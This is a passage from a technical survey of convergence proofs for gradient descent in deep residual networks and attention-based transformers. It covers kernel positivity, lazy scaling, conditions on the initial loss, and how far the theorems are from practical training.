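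μ = (1/n) · b² λ e^(−2κR).

If the initial loss is small enough, gradient descent with a sufficiently small step stays within distance R of its start and multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ημ per step. "Small enough" is a severe requirement. For weights that start at zero, Gaussian-kernel features (κ ≈ 3.73) and a B whose singular values all equal b, the best choice of R turns the condition into roughly

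√L(0) ≤ bλ/(86n).

With 50,000 examples and b = λ = 1, the initial loss has to be below 6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Barboni and colleagues can always meet the condition by choosing A and B. They place the inputs in one set of coordinates, take the outputs from another set that starts at zero, and multiply both A and B by a factor α. The initial loss then depends only on the labels, while b grows with α. For 50,000 images in ten classes, with L(0) = ½, α must be about three million. This is the lazy scaling of Chizat and colleagues. The scaling also pushes the embedded images so far apart that G is nearly the identity matrix, so training on one image hardly affects the output for any other. Alternatively, Barboni and colleagues embed the inputs in a very high dimension, of order n⁴ or more.

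Representing a Gaussian kernel exactly takes infinitely many features, but finitely many random features can approximate it. The number required, which sets the width, is of order q⁸ + qn², up to logarithms and a factor for the failure probability. For CIFAR10 with the scaling approach, q is 3,072 + 10 and q⁸ is about 8 × 10²⁷, but the width does not depend on the number of layers.

In experiments, a convolutional version with 32 channels reached up to 98 per cent test accuracy on MNIST, about one percentage point less than the same network with all its block weights trained. The training loss converged much worse with 4 channels than with 8 or 32, as expected if a higher embedding dimension helps. On CIFAR10, networks reached up to 88 per cent with either fixed or trained inner weights, while the standard ResNet18 reached up to 94 per cent. These runs used ReLU, cross-entropy and small batches,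 none of which the theorem covers.

### Each layer as a probability distribution

In practice, training also changes the weights inside φ. Barboni, Peyré and Vialard (2024), in *Understanding the training of infinitely deep and wide ResNets*, allowed for this by writing each block as an average over its neurons:

v(z) = (1/m) Σ u_j σ(w_j · z + b_j).

The order of the neurons does not matter, so the block depends only on how the triples (u, w, b) are distributed. A block of width m corresponds to m equal point masses, and an infinitely wide block can have a continuous density. Training moves each mass along its own gradient, within its own layer. To measure how far a network has moved, one carries each layer's old distribution to its new one with the smallest possible mean squared distance, then takes the root-mean-square distance over all the mass and all the layers.

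As in Nguyen's proof for ReLU networks, the part of the kernel that comes from the output weights u is enough to bound the gradient. The squared gradient norm is at least of order (λ̄/n)·L, where λ̄ is the smallest eigenvalue of this part averaged over depth. Some layers can therefore have a singular kernel, provided that others do not. Earlier work on this limit had proved that if training converges, it reaches a global minimum. Barboni and colleagues proved that training does converge, exponentially, if λ̄ is positive at the start and the initial loss is small. Their result requires a smooth activation, which rules out ReLU, but allows finite width.

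### Attention in the same framework

Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues (2026), in *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers*, extended the theorem to networks made of attention layers. A transformer works on tokens, vectors of d numbers that each stand for something like a word. In their model, an attention head with trainable matrices Q and V and a trainable vector q computes

head(x) = V · Σ p(y) y, summed over the tokens y in the context of x,

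with weights p(y) that are proportional to exp((Qx + q) · y) and add up to 1. Standard heads have another matrix, which this model absorbs into Q. They lack the bias q, which Barboni and colleagues added because their analysis of the kernel needs it. A layer averages its heads, and each token moves through the depth of the network at the velocity dx/ds that this average gives. In a residual network without attention, every input follows its own path. Here the tokens of a context move together, and the velocity of each depends on where the others are.

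For d = 1 and a context with tokens −1 and 1, the weighted average is tanh(Qx + q), so the head is V tanh(Qx + q), a tanh neuron like those in Zhu's theorem. Other contexts give other activation functions.

A training example consists of a context, an input token and a target for that token's final position. The proof keeps only the part of the kernel that comes from V. This matrix has one row for every token in the training set, including the context tokens whose final positions do not enter the loss. The entry for two tokens is the average over heads of the inner product between the weighted averages that the head computes for them. Let λ_0 here be the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix at the start of training, averaged over depth. If

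L(0) < C (λ_0/n)³,

then gradient flow satisfies L(t) ≤ L(0) exp(−Cλ_0 t/n). The constant C depends on the size of the initial weights.

The cube comes from the argument that keeps the kernel positive:

- If the distribution of heads moves a distance ρ, each entry of the kernel changes by at most a constant times ρ, and the smallest eigenvalue by at most c·n·ρ for some constant c.
- Within a radius R = λ_0/(2cn), the eigenvalue therefore stays above λ_0/2, and the squared gradient is at least of order (λ_0/n)·L.
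- Chatterjee's criterion keeps the flow inside this ball if L(0) is below order (λ_0/n)·R², which is of order (λ_0/n)³.

The heads can move any distance in the mean-field description, but the theorem covers only runs in which they move less than R. With 1,000 examples, and with λ_0 and the constants set to 1, this limit is a root-mean-square movement of 0.0005 per head. The kernel can change only slightly, so the theorem still describes lazy training.

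### When the attention kernel is positive

Barboni and colleagues analyse initialisation with V = 0. No token moves at first, so the kernel is the same at every depth and depends only on the training tokens and the distribution of Q and q. The weighted average in a head is the gradient of g(ξ) = log Σ e^(ξ·y) at ξ = Qx + q, with one function g for each context. They prove that the kernel's rows are linearly independent if no linear combination of these functions, with coefficients not all zero, is affine. The condition fails if one context is a shifted copy of another or if any context has a single token.

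The condition holds if no difference between two tokens of one context equals a difference between two tokens of another. Tokens drawn at random from a density satisfy this requirement with probability one. Text may violate it, because two contexts that contain the same two words in the same positions share a difference. It is only a sufficient requirement, so the kernel can still be positive when the requirement fails. But if two examples have the same context and differ only in their input token, each context token contributes two identical rows and the kernel is singular, even though the two examples need not conflict.

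Close tokens make λ_0 small, as close photographs do. In the tanh example, suppose the input token is 0.9, close to the context token 1. If Q² averages 1, λ_0 is at most 0.0025, and with 1,000 examples (λ_0/n)³ is at most 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷.

This also limits one of the paper's central claims, that the theorem allows infinitely many tokens. A continuous context contains tokens arbitrarily close together, so the smallest eigenvalue, as the paper defines it, is zero. Barboni and colleagues prove for several continuous distributions that no nonzero combination of rows vanishes, and they treat this as equivalent to a positive smallest eigenvalue, but the equivalence holds only for finitely many tokens. The convergence theorem therefore applies only to finitely many distinct tokens. A repair may be possible, because with V = 0 the error signal is nonzero only on the input tokens, and the proof may not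 need the smallest eigenvalue over all tokens.

The number of heads also limits the rank of the kernel, because each head adds a matrix of rank at most d. A layer with 12 heads and token dimension d = 768 therefore has a singular kernel once the training set exceeds 9,216 tokens. Extra layers do not help, because λ_0 is the average of the separate layers' eigenvalues, not the eigenvalue of their sum. The proof of positivity requires biases q spread over the whole space, and hence infinitely many heads.

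### Making the initial loss small

With V = 0 the transformer returns its input unchanged, so the initial loss is half the mean squared distance between the input tokens and their targets. For 1,000 examples, with C and λ_0 set to 1, this loss must be below 10⁻⁹, so the targets must be within about 0.00004 of the inputs. The paper does not explain how to meet this condition.

The scaling from the 2021 paper also works here. If the targets involve only coordinates where the input tokens are zero, one can divide the targets by a large factor α, train, and then multiply the outputs by α. The initial loss falls as 1/α², while λ_0 does not change. For targets of length 1 in the same setting, α has to exceed about 22,000. An ordinary transformer with ordinary targets starts far from this regime.

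### Finite transformers, and transformers in practice

For finite transformers, *On the Convergence of Encoder-only Shallow Transformers* (Wu, Liu et al., 2023) proved that gradient descent converges exponentially with a single attention layer, the usual 1/√m scaling and a width m of order n², where n is the number of training examples. For 50,000 examples, n² is 2.5 billion, ignoring constants. Song et al. (2024) refined the result. *Global Convergence in Training Large-Scale Transformers* (Gao, Cao et al., 2024) and Qin et al. (2026) studied deep transformers with residual connections.

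*Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers* (2026) lowers the required width to order log n for a multi-head transformer whose weights stay near their initial values. The result must depend on labels that such a small network can fit. If the token dimension is fixed and n is large, the network has far fewer parameters than examples, so K is singular and zero error cannot be guaranteed for arbitrary labels.

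None of these theorems guarantees that training error falls exponentially for transformers as practitioners train them. Language models normally use causal attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues exclude causal attention because it breaks symmetries their proofs rely on. Their model also leaves out the feed-forward and normalisation layers of standard transformers, and it assumes gradient flow, while practitioners use Adam on small batches. It keeps the token dimension fixed as the number of heads grows, whereas practitioners usually increase the two together.

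The transformer theorem also requires a loss that satisfies the PL condition as a function of the network's output. The squared loss does, but the cross-entropy used to train language models does not. When an example's cross-entropy ℓ is small, its squared gradient with respect to the outputs is of order ℓ², not ℓ. Barboni and colleagues derived the lower bound of this order in 2021. With an inequality of this kind, the loss falls like 1/t instead of exponentially, even if the kernel is perfectly conditioned.
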